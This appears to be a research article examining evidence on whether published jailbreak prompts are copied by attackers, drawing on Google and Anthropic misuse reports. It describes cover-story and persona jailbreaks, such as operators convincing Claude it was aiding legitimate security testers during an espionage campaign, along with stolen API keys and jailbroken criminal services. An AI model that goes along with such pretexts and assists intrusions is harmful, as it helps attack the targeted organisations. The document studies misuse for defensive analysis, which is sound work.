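| GTG-1002 on Claude | Cover story, apparently its own | Yes | Break-ins at some of about 30 targets | Probably human hackers, more slowly |
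| Weapons developers in Yemen on Claude | Disguised their purpose | Partly | Help with guidance software | Their own offline tools |
| Virus researchers' platform on Claude | None | Claude blocked the request | None reported | A more permissive model |

### Copied prompts that failed on Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks government-backed hackers through their infrastructure and other technical signals. It used those signals to find their activity on Gemini, then reviewed what they had typed. Groups from more than 20 countries had used the chatbot, but Google saw only a handful of attempts with public jailbreak prompts. The users pasted in a prompt and changed little except the final instruction, and Gemini refused.

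One group added requests for computer code to the prompts it had copied. Gemini wrote a short script to convert data between formats, then refused to write the same script in a different programming language. The group also used another public prompt to request a program that floods a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

This case meets most of the conditions for copycat misuse, because the group found a public prompt, copied it and wanted to do harm with it. But the jailbreak didn't work, and even a working one would have helped the group little, because anyone can already buy attacks that flood websites with traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group showed a prompt from Pliny the Liberator's online collection as an example of a public jailbreak, but did not link it to any of the hackers.

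Google found these groups by who they were, not by searching for jailbreaks, so the same records would have included any group whose copied prompt had worked. This makes the results unusually useful, but reviewers would still have had to recognise the jailbreak, and "a handful" is too vague to turn into a rate. The findings also cover only government-backed groups that Google already knew about. These groups usually have their own programmers, so they need ready-made prompts less than novice criminals do.

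Most of the misuse didn't require a jailbreak, so the groups had no need to read about one first. They used Gemini to research targets, translate text and fix code. Fortune (2025) reported that attempts to get round Gemini's guardrails were less common.

### Cover stories that worked

By November 2025, Google was reporting attempts that took more thought. A China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that the group had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the group gave an innocent reason for asking, and Gemini provided information that could help with an attack. The group used the same excuse in later requests about phishing and breaking into software, until Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

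Google Threat Intelligence Group did not say whether the group using the excuse had invented it or read about it. The group could easily have invented it, since novices in *Don't Listen To Me* who had seen no examples of jailbreaks often came up with a pretext after their plain requests failed. A cover story also has no distinctive wording that an investigator could trace to a forum post. Investigators are therefore most likely to notice copying when someone pastes a prompt almost unchanged, which is also when the developer is most likely to have blocked the prompt.

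An Iranian group used similar excuses after Gemini refused its requests. The group also asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

Another cover story led to much more serious harm. In 2025, a suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the programming tool Claude Code for espionage. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and sometimes succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and added defences to detect such attacks.

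eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* reported that the operators had convinced Claude it was helping legitimate security testers. People did only about 10–20% of the work, mostly approving major decisions. A pasted prompt can be enough to get a single forbidden answer, but GTG-1002 needed Claude to keep working through a long operation, so its story had to remain believable throughout. The case is good evidence that serious misuse can happen without a famous jailbreak. It is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, who have less time and money to develop a story of their own.

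Developers can't block every request that comes with such an excuse. Google pointed out that the China-linked group's questions would have been harmless from someone whose excuse was true. Anthropic has the same difficulty with the security-testing loophole that LayerX found in Claude. Publicity may matter less for this kind of jailbreak than for a distinctive prompt, because many people can think of the excuse themselves and the developer can't fully block it even after learning about it.

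In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a Chinese group, APT31, that invented a scenario to get Gemini's help in analysing weaknesses at specific US targets. The May edition used the term "persona-driven jailbreaking" for another group's attempt to have Gemini act as a security expert. Using a persona is not evidence of copying, because many ordinary users also ask chatbots to play an expert. The groups might still have picked up the idea from public jailbreaks such as DAN, which had made personas famous more than three years earlier.

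### Getting help without a jailbreak

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its 16 case studies on hacking, conventional weapons and biology describes anyone using a published jailbreak prompt, but the case studies often omit the wording of users' requests, so a copied prompt could have gone unmentioned.

The report is also the best available evidence of what followed the publicity about Fable 5 in June. Only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and in that case an AI developer was using Claude's answers to train a rival model. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been online for only about nine weeks by the end of August, and investigations take time.

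Some users got help by making their requests look harmless. Claude accepted about one in ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently on small tasks that revealed little about their purpose. The weapons developers in Yemen also hid what their software was for. Anthropic blocked many but not all of their requests, and they went on to test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success. They had also built simulation tools that would keep working after Anthropic banned the developers.

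Malware can also rely on such requests. HONESTCUE, a program Google found in September 2025, requests pieces of code from Gemini while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group said that the program's built-in prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. A model has no reason to refuse such a prompt, so the programmer doesn't need a jailbreak.

Other users hid their identity. A lone French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude through stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid account. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. A stolen key makes the attacker's traffic look like the customer's and bills the customer for it, but it doesn't turn off the model's safeguards.

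Users whose requests Claude refuses can also try another model. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developers had set it up to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. For these scientists, a published Claude jailbreak would have added little to what the platform already provided.

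In a similar case, though, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used Claude for weeks, but only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's safeguards blocked the work on stronger models. Anthropic estimated that this help was limited and mostly clerical. A working jailbreak for a stronger model could have been valuable to the researcher, so lack of need can't fully explain why no copying was reported in these cases.

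Investigators did find other things being passed around:

- **Attack software.** Several hacking operations ran on PentAGI or similar public programs, which coordinate AI agents through the steps of an attack. Anyone can download them.
- **Private manuals.** A local state security bureau in China wrote a guide to using AI for its daily reports. The guide included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state.
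- **Training.** Someone running an influence operation was preparing a course to teach others the same workflow.

The manual let officials reuse a prompt without any public source, so measures to limit publicity would not have affected that reuse.

Well-resourced attackers can also search for weaknesses themselves. One AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. It wanted to copy a model's abilities rather than get help with a crime, but a criminal group with enough money could search for jailbreaks in much the same way.

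### What underground sellers offer

A criminal who can't jailbreak a model can pay for a service that claims to have done it. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of malicious services built on language models, examined 212 of them. The services offered to write malware, phishing emails and fake websites. The newsletter article *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* reported that most were not very effective, but added that automated crime may not need a high success rate to be profitable.

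Some sellers built these services on uncensored models, which lack the usual safety training or filters, so they needed no jailbreak. Others used publicly available models. Tech Policy Press emphasised that some of the services ran on OpenAI's models, and a seller using those would often have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The total of 212 therefore includes services that needed no jailbreak, and sellers who did use one may not have copied it from a public source. The figure is also old, and the market has changed a great deal since.

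A more recent example is Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as an independent AI for criminals. Google's February 2026 investigation found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* quoted Google as saying it was "not a custom AI" and that Gemini was one of the products behind it. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* described the practice as passing off jailbroken public models as handmade tools.

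Services like this make copying hard to trace. If a seller takes a prompt from a public forum and builds it into a product, hundreds of customers can use the prompt without ever seeing it, and they may not know that the model is jailbroken. The original publication could still have made the service possible, so a search for people who personally copied the prompt would miss some of the publication's effects.

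Many attackers can avoid jailbroken services. In June 2025 Google identified malware that the Russian group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The malware got its commands by prompting Qwen, a model anyone can download, in plain language. Google Threat Intelligence Group called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in a live operation. Neither of the two prompts Google published contains a jailbreak.

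The size of the market for jailbreaks is much harder to judge. Google's investigators follow advertisements and discussions on English- and Russian-language forums, and reported in November 2025 that the market for criminal AI tools had matured. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as useful for phishing. Advertisements are good evidence of what sellers think criminals want, but they don't show that a product works or that anyone has bought it.

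Counts of forum mentions have the same weakness. One seller who posts the same advertisement 50 times produces 50 mentions, while a service with 1,000 customers who never discuss it might produce one. Mentions also rise when members share a news story or complain about fraud, which is common enough to affect the counts. Anthropic, for example, found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their account details.

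### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these investigations compares misuse of a named jailbreak before and after its publication. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but it would be very hard for outsiders to make because developers hold the conversation logs.

In November 2025, Anthropic described how the group GTG-1002 organised AI agents, and by September 2026 it reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same approach. This is the nearest thing to evidence of copying after publicity, but the approach isn't a jailbreak, and Anthropic didn't give counts for the two periods. Attackers could also have learned it without hearing of GTG-1002, because public programs such as PentAGI offer much the same thing.

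Even a developer with complete logs would have to allow for changes in detection. The number of cases it records is the true number, *N*, multiplied by the share it detects, *d*. The change in recorded cases is therefore

$$\frac{\text{recorded after}}{\text{recorded before}}=\frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{d_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a company detects 10% of the uses of an obscure technique, then reads the published description and builds a detector that catches 60%. Recorded cases will rise sixfold even if nobody new has tried the technique. (Both percentages are invented.)

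The company could correct for this by running the new detector on conversations from before publication, as long as it still had them. With Anthropic's 30-day retention period, if a team started work two months after a jailbreak became public, the earlier conversations would be gone unless someone had saved them. Some customers also have agreements that the developer will store nothing. The virus researchers' platform used a zero-retention service of this kind to hide its content from Anthropic.

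Company reports also tend to leave out failed attempts. A refused request has no victim and makes a dull case study, so companies have little reason to write about it. Google's January 2025 report is a valuable exception. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. This choice tends to exclude copycats in particular, because pasting a well-known prompt isn't novel.

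News reports are a poor substitute because counting them, like counting the OECD's incident entries, partly measures publicity. They work well for finding out what kinds of misuse occur. Google DeepMind (2024) used them to classify misuse of generative AI, separating people who exploited a system's ordinary abilities from those who compromised the system, for instance by jailbreaking it.

### Little copying or little visibility

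Few copycats have been documented, possibly because few exist. Google's records from January 2025 support this for government-backed groups, because its investigators had identified the groups independently and could see what they typed. These groups had easier ways to get help, including harmless-looking requests and other companies' models. Investigators have also recognised copied attack software, so they might notice copied jailbreaks if these were common.

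But software is much easier to recognise than a prompt. A program such as PentAGI has a name and a set of files, whereas a user can reword a prompt in a minute and a seller can keep it hidden. Sometimes investigators never see the prompt. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and it concluded from the style of their code that an AI model had helped them. It didn't believe the model was Gemini. The code alone can't show whether the criminals used a jailbreak or, if they did, where they found it.

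Developers' own samples are limited in a similar way. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found all of these accounts, so the sample leaves out anyone who used a copied jailbreak without being noticed. A larger sample chosen in the same way would also leave them out.

Small numbers add to the uncertainty. Suppose that Anthropic's 16 case studies were a random sample of serious misuse, and that Anthropic would have mentioned any copied prompt. Finding none would still be compatible with copying in up to about 17% of cases, since

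$$1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.17$$

is the highest share that would leave a 5% chance of seeing none in 16. Anthropic didn't choose the cases at random, so the true share could be higher still.

The evidence that copying is rare is therefore fairly good for established state-backed groups and poor for everyone else. Low-skilled criminals have the most to gain from a ready-made prompt, but companies know less about who they are and rarely publish details of the criminals' failed attempts. Investigators could apply Google's approach to people whom the police had identified from other evidence, such as bank records or seized computers, and examine their chatbot conversations. That would show how many had pasted a public jailbreak, including those whose attempts had failed and those whom the developer had never noticed.
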